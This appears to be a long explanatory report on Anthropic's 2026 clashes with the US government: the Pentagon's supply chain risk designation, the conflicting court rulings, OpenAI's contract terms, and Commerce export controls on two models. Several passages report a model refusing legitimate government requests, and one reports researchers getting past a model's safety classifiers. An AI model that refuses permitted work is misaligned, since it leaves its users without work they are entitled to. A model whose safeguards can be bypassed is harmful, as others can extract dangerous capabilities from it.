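Amodei and Hegseth met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

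On 26 February, Amodei (2026) refused the Pentagon's demand in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He called the two threats contradictory because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. The two beliefs are compatible, since an army has most reason to worry about a supplier it distrusts when it cannot do without the product. But the remedies conflicted, because it made little sense to force Anthropic to provide Claude if Claude was too dangerous to use.

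By then Anthropic had received new contract wording, which it said made "virtually no progress" on the two exclusions, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026).

### The exclusion

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

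Civilian agencies complied quickly. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended Claude on its AI platform that day, and the government's personnel office blocked access. The Treasury followed on Monday. The State Department switched its chatbot from Claude to OpenAI, according to PPC Land's *Judge blocks Pentagon from blacklisting Anthropic over AI safety stance*.

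The Pentagon prepared its formal justification afterwards. Michael's four-page memorandum on the risk is dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March. Anthropic received two letters on 4 March, each based on a different procurement statute. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all Pentagon systems within 180 days, by about 1 September. Two courts later disagreed about whether the government had acted lawfully.

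Talks were still under way on the morning of 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the determination, when Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The designation may have been a bargaining tool, or Michael may still have been trying to settle a dispute that his superiors had already decided. Either way, his email is hard to reconcile with his own memorandum, which called Anthropic an unacceptable threat.

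Removing Claude was also awkward for the military. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that until recently Claude had been the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost during the transition.

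### The government's case

The government's main argument was that a software company has no democratic mandate, whereas voters elect the president, who appoints the people who run the military, and Congress and the courts set the legal limits. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, makes the argument more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, contending that a supplier that can withhold, alter or attach conditions to a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage.

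Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the exclusions. Anthropic could see this as flexibility, but the Pentagon saw a supplier asking for a role in its decisions. An officer defending a base against a drone swarm might have only seconds to respond, too little time to call a company. Words such as "mass" and "fully autonomous" also leave room for disagreement, and an officer who is unsure whether a contract allows something may hesitate when delay is dangerous.

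The government was also concerned that Claude might refuse requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic and its partners worked with the agency to fix the problem, but a similar refusal during a battle could lead to deaths.

But the contractual exclusions could not have caused such a refusal. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude, and it cannot change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it. If the Pentagon had broken the terms, Anthropic could have complained or declined to supply the next model, but it could not have stopped an operation. A refusal could still come from the model's training. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new model before approving it, but those tests may miss rare behaviour. In later court filings, the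 government stressed the risk that Anthropic might secretly build its own moral judgments into a model in advance. It conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody can fully inspect, so its case depended on whether it could trust Anthropic in particular.

### Anthropic's case

Amodei wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current frontier models were not reliable enough to control them and could endanger both soldiers and civilians. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving their reliability and that the Pentagon had not accepted. Anthropic had tested the models and knew their weaknesses, so its opinion on this deserved some weight.

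Amodei argued that obeying the law would not be enough to address concerns about surveillance. The American government can buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. A single record may reveal little, and analysts have never had time to assemble the records of millions of people. A capable model could automatically combine them into a full picture of almost anyone's life. Anthropic also feared that a model might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

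A company that refuses to sell a product for some purpose does not prevent Congress from authorising that purpose or the Pentagon from finding another seller. This is a reply to the objection that Congress should fill any such gaps in the law. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon could choose its contractors. His position is strongest when several suppliers offer similar models, and weaker when the military depends on one, as it did on Anthropic for classified work until early 2026.

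The Pentagon said it had no intention of using Claude for either excluded purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the exclusions would barely have limited its use of Claude in 2026, and the two sides were mostly fighting over who would decide on such uses later, when models are more reliable and officials may have different plans.

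### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes excerpts from its contract for classified systems. OpenAI announced three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. The contract expresses these limits differently from Anthropic's exclusions.

| Subject | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's agreement |
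|---|---|---|
| General permission | Most uses, with two fixed exclusions | "All lawful purposes", with the limits below |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even if it is legal | 28 February: no "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, as consistent with listed laws. 2 March: no intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased personal data |
| Autonomous weapons | No use in fully autonomous weapons while models are unreliable | No independent direction of such weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
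| Other high-stakes decisions | No separate exclusion | No automated decision where the same rules require human approval |
| Technical control | Anthropic cannot see prompts or alter installed models | OpenAI runs the models from the cloud with its own filters, and its cleared staff take part |

On weapons, OpenAI's contract is weaker than the terms Anthropic sought, which would have ruled out a use that American law allowed. OpenAI's clause applies only where another rule requires human control, so it adds little protection if no such rule exists. OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed and that later changes cannot loosen it. The published wording only partly supports this, because it gives a date for the Pentagon directive that requires testing of autonomous systems but not for the policies that require human control. In June the White House's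 *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required Hegseth to update that directive within 90 days. If a new version relaxed human control, OpenAI and the Pentagon could disagree about which version applies.

OpenAI relies more on technical limits. It supplies its models only through the cloud, not on devices such as drones, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. The cloud-only restriction is an obstacle for a weapon that must work without a connection, but less of an obstacle for one that stays in contact with a data centre.

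The surveillance clause changed considerably in a few days. The first version mostly repeated existing law, which Anthropic considered inadequate. The text added on 2 March covers "commercially acquired" personal information, which addresses Amodei's main example. It may also forbid some surveillance that Anthropic would have allowed, because it is not limited to mass surveillance. But it covers only intentional or deliberate surveillance, and Anthropic had also worried about what a model might collect by accident. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use OpenAI's services under this agreement and would need a new one.

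OpenAI kept more control over its models than Anthropic had. It can update its filters while the Pentagon is using the system, check whether anyone has crossed its red lines, and end the contract if the government breaches it. This is much closer to the power the Pentagon said it feared Anthropic would have. The Pentagon may have accepted these terms because OpenAI agreed to the principle of all lawful uses and presented its limits as consistent with existing law, while Anthropic asked for limits that went beyond the law. The agreement therefore suggests that the Pentagon objected more to a supplier claiming it could overrule the law than to technical safeguards.

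OpenAI said it signed partly to calm the conflict. It asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer and told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk. OpenAI also obtained a classified contract on the day its main competitor lost its place, and its statement can't show how much that opportunity influenced the timing. In a memo to his staff, Amodei called the deal's safety measures "safety theater". After the memo leaked, he apologised for its tone and said it did not reflect his considered views.

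### Other suppliers

Hegseth's January instruction applied to every Pentagon contract for AI services, including any with Google, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. These companies could try to add limits, as OpenAI did, but without an exemption they would have to accept the basic permission for all lawful uses. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* describes a plan, announced by Hegseth at SpaceX, to put xAI's Grok on both classified and unclassified Pentagon networks. Google signed its own classified agreement in April, over the objections of some employees.

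As in 2025, having several suppliers strengthened the Pentagon's position. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, Mowshowitz calls the all lawful uses wording highly unusual. The wording became much harder to refuse once a leading competitor had signed a version of it.

### How employees reacted

On 26 February more than 100 Google employees wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for similar limits on military use of Google's Gemini models, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). Far more employees had signed the 2018 letter against Project Maven, which asked Google to end its military work rather than limit it.

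Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) lists employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, among those who backed its request to suspend the designation. Technology workers also published an open letter asking the Pentagon and Congress to withdraw it, according to AI Productivity's *Tech workers sign open letter asking DoD to drop Anthropic supply-chain risk*. These protests could show judges and politicians that the dispute mattered beyond one company, but they did not stop OpenAI or Google from signing their own agreements.

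### What the exclusion cost Anthropic

The formal designation was much narrower than Hegseth's post. Amodei said the letter restricted the use of Claude only as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, and that contractors could still use it for unrelated work. On 24 March a government lawyer told the court that Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity had "absolutely no legal effect at all". Until then, customers had to decide for almost four weeks how seriously to take his public order.

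More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it, and within days the dispute had delayed deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, the text of the court's March order. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. A financial services company paused talks over a $50 million contract, Anthropic's lawyer told the judge, according to ArcaMax.

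Anthropic's larger figures were forecasts it made to win a court order, so it had a reason to emphasise the danger. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, estimated that the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Only hundreds of millions of that came from work for the Pentagon. At Anthropic's average revenue in the first half of the year, even $500 million would have been less than a week's income. The bigger threat was that private customers would leave to protect their own government business.

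A court order of 26 March suspended the main measures before their full effect was clear. Anthropic's revenue kept growing, and investors valued the company at around $1.5 trillion when it listed in November. The exclusion clearly did not ruin Anthropic, but the company's growth could have hidden a loss of several billion dollars. Its experience is also weak evidence of what a smaller developer, with slower growth or more government customers, could afford to refuse.

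## What the courts decided about Anthropic's exclusion, March to November 2026

On 9 March 2026 Anthropic challenged its exclusion in two courts, because Hegseth had designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes. It won in California in August and lost in Washington in September. The statutes define a supply chain risk differently, so the opposite rulings on the designations do not necessarily reflect a disagreement about what either law means. But the courts also disagreed on whether the government had punished Anthropic for its public statements.

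### Two definitions of a supply chain risk

Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code began as part of the 2011 defence authorisation act. Congress worried that a hostile state could hide malicious code or counterfeit parts in the computer systems the Pentagon bought from a global industry. Section 4713 of title 41 comes from a later law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
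|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What it protects | National security systems, such as those used for intelligence or weapons | Information technology products that the act covers |
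| Milder measures | The secretary must find that none is reasonably available | The same |
| Result for Anthropic | California court set the designation aside, 27 August | Washington court upheld the designation, 25 September |

Much of the litigation depended on the meaning of the last verb in each list. "Subvert" implies hostility to the system's owner. "Manipulate" is less clear, since a thief can manipulate a lock and a doctor can manipulate a dislocated shoulder.

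### The interim orders

On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, blocked the president's order that all agencies stop using Claude, Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, and the § 3252 designation. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides agreed to put the appeal on hold until the Washington court ruled.

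That court, the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, refused on 8 April to suspend the § 4713 designation. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but described its interests as "primarily financial", according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*. They gave more weight to the danger of judges managing the Pentagon's AI purchases during a war. They did not decide whether the designation was lawful, but heard arguments on that question on 19 May.

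The two orders left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but able to work for other agencies. Defence contractors could use Claude except in their work for the Pentagon.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei, had argued in his memorandum that Anthropic was a supply chain risk under § 3252 because its terms gave it an "operational veto". Lin held that the statute is aimed at covert acts, not at positions a supplier takes openly in contract talks. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions had described the threat as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

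The government replied that Anthropic's hostility made later sabotage plausible. Lin found nothing in the record to support this. She reasoned that many software suppliers could hide something in an update, and that Anthropic differed from them only in having questioned the Pentagon and explained its refusal in public. Government lawyers also argued that AI models are too "enormous and opaque" to inspect like a piece of hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). But the Pentagon tests each Claude model on the kinds of task it plans to use it for, and the government offered Lin no evidence that these tests were inadequate.

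Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work, but his six identical letters to congressional committees discussed none. Pentagon regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, but a week later he filed another statement that discussed only the risk from new versions of the model.

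To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its protected speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions. The government could still win by showing that it would have done the same anyway. Lin found direct evidence of the motive in the officials' words. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. Yet the Pentagon had worked under the two exclusions for about two years and given Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

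Officials also continued to work with Anthropic after calling it a threat. In April the company announced Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity skills, and discussed possible collaboration with the White House. The US District Court for the Northern District of California cited news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun to use the model. Lin considered this inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

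She also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before it acted. Anthropic could then have corrected Michael's belief that it was able to alter a model already in use.

Lin rejected the claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she did not stop the Pentagon from ending its contracts with Anthropic by ordinary means. The America First Policy Institute agreed with her that a court should not stop its review because the government invokes "national security". But it objected that she had given too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful uses.

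### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the § 4713 designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Katsas began with Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse certain tasks, restrictions that had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. Katsas concluded that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" that depended on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s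 Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

He took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". A developer arranges how a model will behave when it trains the model, so training in a restriction counts as manipulation.

This reasoning depends on a prediction. The refusals described in the California case came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude, whereas only the contract imposed the two exclusions on the Pentagon. The evidence shows that Anthropic could train restrictions into a model and had done so for other customers, but not that it had enforced the Pentagon exclusions this way. The majority required only that Hegseth have reasonable grounds for concern, which is much easier to show.

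Anthropic argued that words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously" showed that Congress meant to cover only people with bad motives. Katsas disagreed, because people can manipulate things without bad intent. He wrote that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Anthropic's later petition and reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. He accepted that Lin could reasonably find that Anthropic had no hostile motive, but said that § 4713, unlike § 3252, does not require one. The wording somewhat supports his reading, since "maliciously" would be unnecessary if every item in the list already required malice.

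Anthropic also said the Pentagon could have ended its contracts without labeling it a national security threat. Katsas thought an ordinary termination for the same stated reasons would have been just as damaging. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, he accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow and expensive review of every system that used Claude.

Katsas doubted that the label had done much harm, since Anthropic's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion. Lin had dismissed similar evidence because her injunction had been protecting the company. But no court suspended the § 4713 designation, so Anthropic's growth suggests that it could withstand that narrower measure.

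The majority found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond after the designation. The judges considered the war with Iran, which had begun within days of the dispute, a good reason to act before hearing from the company. They treated Hegseth's procedural failings as harmless because they believed earlier consultation would not have changed his decision. Lin had rejected that argument because Hegseth might have decided differently with better information.

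### Why the courts disagreed about retaliation

Katsas agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech, but he found "no causal connection" between it and the exclusion. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without reprisal, and the Pentagon had continued to negotiate after Amodei published his views. According to the majority, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential.

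Both courts relied on the fact that negotiations had continued. Lin reasoned that officials who really feared sabotage would have stopped negotiating, so their security argument was a pretext. Katsas reasoned that they would also have stopped if they had wanted to punish speech, so the contract must have been the reason. Alternatively, the Pentagon may have used the designation to force Anthropic to accept its terms, in which case the sabotage claim was a pretext but the motive was not mainly to punish speech.

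Hegseth's ultimatum fits this explanation, since he offered to drop his threats if Anthropic signed. So does the treatment of OpenAI, which had accepted all lawful uses and kept its contract even though it publicly opposed the designation. Michael's memorandum is the best evidence against this explanation, because in it he gave Anthropic's conduct in the press as a reason for the designation. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, points out that the majority gave weight to Anthropic's concerns about the government's "AI-first" approach. That is hard to reconcile with a finding that Anthropic's views played no part.

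The courts also reviewed different measures. Katsas considered only the § 4713 designation, which keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and out of the work contractors do for the Pentagon. Lin also had to consider the president's ban at agencies with no military role and Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic. A disagreement over military uses of Claude does not explain either ban well, so she had more reason than Katsas to suspect punishment.

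### The dissent and an ordinary supplier

Henderson thought that "otherwise manipulate" should take its meaning from the words before it, so that § 4713 covers only subversive or deceptive manipulation. Courts often read lists this way. If a lease forbids a tenant to smash, burn or otherwise alter the walls, a judge might well decide that the tenant can still hang a picture. She wrote that Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, and did not mean the law to cover an American company that openly built safety restrictions into its product. She warned that a contractor would now have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk a designation.

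The National Law Review analysis gives two examples of how far the majority's definition could reach: software updates and suspension of service for nonpayment. Both would apply to a company that sells the Pentagon mapping software over the internet, updates it monthly and may suspend service if an invoice goes unpaid for 60 days. The company counts as "any person". Because updates change how the software works, the ability to send them could count as an ability to manipulate it. Suspension would deny the Pentagon the use of the software, even if the company only wanted to be paid. The secretary could therefore find a supply chain risk before the company had done anything unusual.

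He would still have to find that exclusion was necessary and that no milder measure was reasonably available, but the majority deferred to Hegseth on both points. Section 3252 requires grounds to suspect subversion by an adversary, which an unpaid invoice would not provide.

These examples go beyond what the court decided. Katsas relied on past refusals and an open dispute, so a later court could decide that a supplier with neither poses no real risk. But the definition gives little basis for that distinction. For now, an ordinary supplier's best protection is probably that the Pentagon needs its product.

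### Safeguards in training and safeguards in a contract

A contractual limit leaves the model able to do the task, whereas a limit trained into the model may make it refuse. Trained limits are usually the more effective safeguard, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling makes them legally riskier for a developer that sells to the government. A contractual limit also carries some legal risk, because Katsas treated Anthropic's terms as a sign of what the company might train into a later model.

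The ruling doesn't prohibit trained safeguards. Developers can keep them for private customers, and the Pentagon can agree to them. The Pentagon allowed OpenAI to run its own filters, for example. But OpenAI can change those filters during use, so it also seems to meet the majority's definition of a supply chain risk. Its safeguards therefore depend partly on whether the Pentagon continues to accept them.

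The phrase "arrange, operate, or control" could also describe almost everything a developer does in training, including the work that makes a model follow its users' intentions. The definition does not distinguish a model that refuses to fire a weapon from one that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent. A developer could limit the effect on everyone else by giving the Pentagon a separate version with fewer refusals, as Anthropic had already done, and leaving its public models unchanged.

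According to MeriTalk, seventeen former national security officials from Republican and Democratic administrations told the court that no company can promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation. It is too soon to know whether developers have changed how they train their models because of the ruling.

The Pentagon still has reason to worry about refusals that its tests miss. But commanders can test for and plan around a restriction they know about, while a hidden one may surprise them. Disclosing its restrictions would make a developer much safer from designation under Henderson's reading, but would not help under the majority's.

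### What contractors have to do

The ban applies to contractors through clauses in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's general purchasing rules; the ruling did not itself ban Claude from any contract. A contractor whose contract includes these clauses may have to find out where it uses Anthropic's products, report that use and stop it. The main clause forbids use "as part of the performance of the contract". The National Law Review analysis raises the question of whether that includes an accounting or personnel system that runs on Claude and only indirectly supports the work.

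A contractor whose staff use the same software for military and private customers may find it cheaper to remove Claude everywhere than to separate the two kinds of work. Contractors have also received variously worded requests to certify that they do not use Anthropic's products. The designation could therefore deprive Anthropic of business that the law allows, even though Lin's ruling had removed Hegseth's much broader ban on dealing with the company.

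### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its decision, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor. It also said that Hegseth had bypassed the statute's notice requirements, that the ruling conflicted with the court's earlier decisions on due process, and that the majority had ignored evidence of retaliation. Varona (2026) reports in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* that Anthropic told the court the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

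Former officials supported Anthropic in a brief on 20 October. They included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and the former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan. They argued that Hegseth had announced his conclusion before his department supplied the reasons. They also thought the exclusion could deprive the government of access to advanced models such as Mythos.

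A think tank aligned with President Trump filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, citing Anthropic's own statements about the threats that frontier models pose to the world (Foretek, 2026). Those statements show that Anthropic considers the technology dangerous, but they apply to its competitors' models too. On 18 November the government asked the full court to refuse a rehearing, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026). That argument is hard to accept if the majority's definition covers as many suppliers as its critics believe.

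Full courts seldom agree to rehear a case. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the dissent, the conflict with Lin's ruling and the importance of the issues improve Anthropic's chances. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. When he wrote on 20 November, the petition was still pending and the designation remained in force.

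## Export controls on two released models, June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for every customer. At the time, Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon's supply chain risk designation in court. The Pentagon had objected that Anthropic restricted its models too much, but Commerce acted after officials concluded that the safeguards on Fable 5 were too weak.

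### Eighteen days offline

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with restrictions on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. It warned that without them the model "could be misused to cause serious damage" (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme to help companies and agencies find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

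Fable 5's cybersecurity protection relies heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look dangerous. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic set them cautiously, so they also block many harmless requests. In the weeks before the release, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations helped Anthropic test the safeguards. None found a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) that worked across a wide range of tasks, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

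Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 do some security work that the classifiers should have blocked. Their report reached the government. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which republished a Bloomberg report.

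Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from Americans too. Its older models stayed available. Anthropic began talks with officials within days, and senior executives, including co-founder Tom Brown, led its side. Amodei kept his distance, and people close to the talks told Bloomberg that this had reduced friction, according to The Next Web (2026).

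| Date in 2026 | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Selected Glasswing partners | The public |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | More than 100 American institutions that the government had approved | No customers |
| 1 July | The approved institutions, with others to follow | The public worldwide |

Lutnick's letter of 26 June also exempted the approved institutions' foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. He kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the licence requirement for both models, but Anthropic continued to coordinate with the government on which other Glasswing partners, American or foreign, would get Mythos 5.

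### The disputed danger and the price of the lifting

The government feared that people could get past Fable 5's safeguards and use the capabilities that had led Anthropic to keep Mythos 5 from the public. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. A senior official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

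Anthropic answered that the method was narrow and gave access only to routine defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws when given the reported tasks. The report also contained one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce it. If these tests are right, the order did little to keep the reported abilities from foreign attackers, who could have used a Chinese model instead. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they cover one reported method, not everything Fable 5 might do without its safeguards.

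Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

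There is unusually good evidence in this case that outside pressure changed a safeguard. The order named the models, and Anthropic built the new protection during the talks that followed, even though it thought the original method posed little danger. It is harder to say how much safer the change made anyone.

Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- it will give officials early access to models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on them, so that they can test both before a broad release;
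- it will quickly report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- it will provide staff and computing capacity for joint research;
- it will help to write a voluntary security and testing standard for the industry.

Anthropic had already been doing some of this work with the government for nearly two years. None of it gives officials a formal right to refuse a release. But according to DW, Lutnick said he could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. Anthropic had just lost its two newest models for 18 days, so it would have to take that seriously.

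### Can using a model be an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction, with immediate effect and no public consultation. Commerce has often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Nvidia received some in 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

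Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers cited in the letter to Anthropic. The first is a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a BIS regulation, *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, which applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Officials review licence applications under this regulation with a presumption of denial, so a licence requirement is close to a ban.

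Lutnick's order went far beyond those countries. It applied the same licence requirement to a programmer at a British hospital as to a Russian intelligence officer. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce some reason to worry about foreign military intelligence, but they know of no precedent for a licence requirement that covers every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

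The order applied to people inside the United States through the deemed export rule. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. For example, a Texas company that shows controlled source code to an engineer from India has exported it to India. The rule does not apply to permanent residents.

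This fits a model's weights reasonably well. Weights are the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Some of Anthropic's foreign employees work with the weights directly. Customers never receive them. They send requests over the internet to a model running on computers that Anthropic controls, and get back answers.

BIS had previously treated that kind of remote use as a service, telling companies in opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export of the software. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* says the 2014 opinion applies as long as users do not download the software. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, according to Baker McKenzie's *US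 House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that Commerce did not yet have this power, though legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt.

The first of the government's two possible replies is that access can give away the technology itself, because a rival can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to reverse engineering a program from object code, the form that a computer runs. That is also possible with enough work, yet the deemed export rule expressly excludes object code.

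The other reply concerns a model's answers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests that instructions for a cyberattack could themselves count as controlled technology, and a user clearly receives those. This seems the better argument, but it would support controls on dangerous answers more easily than a ban on all use. It would justify the ban only if Anthropic's safeguards could not stop such answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could. The letter also controlled the models as a whole and did not identify any dangerous answers.

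The one lawsuit that directly challenged the order ended before a court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Commerce can therefore make the same claim again, because no court has ruled against it.

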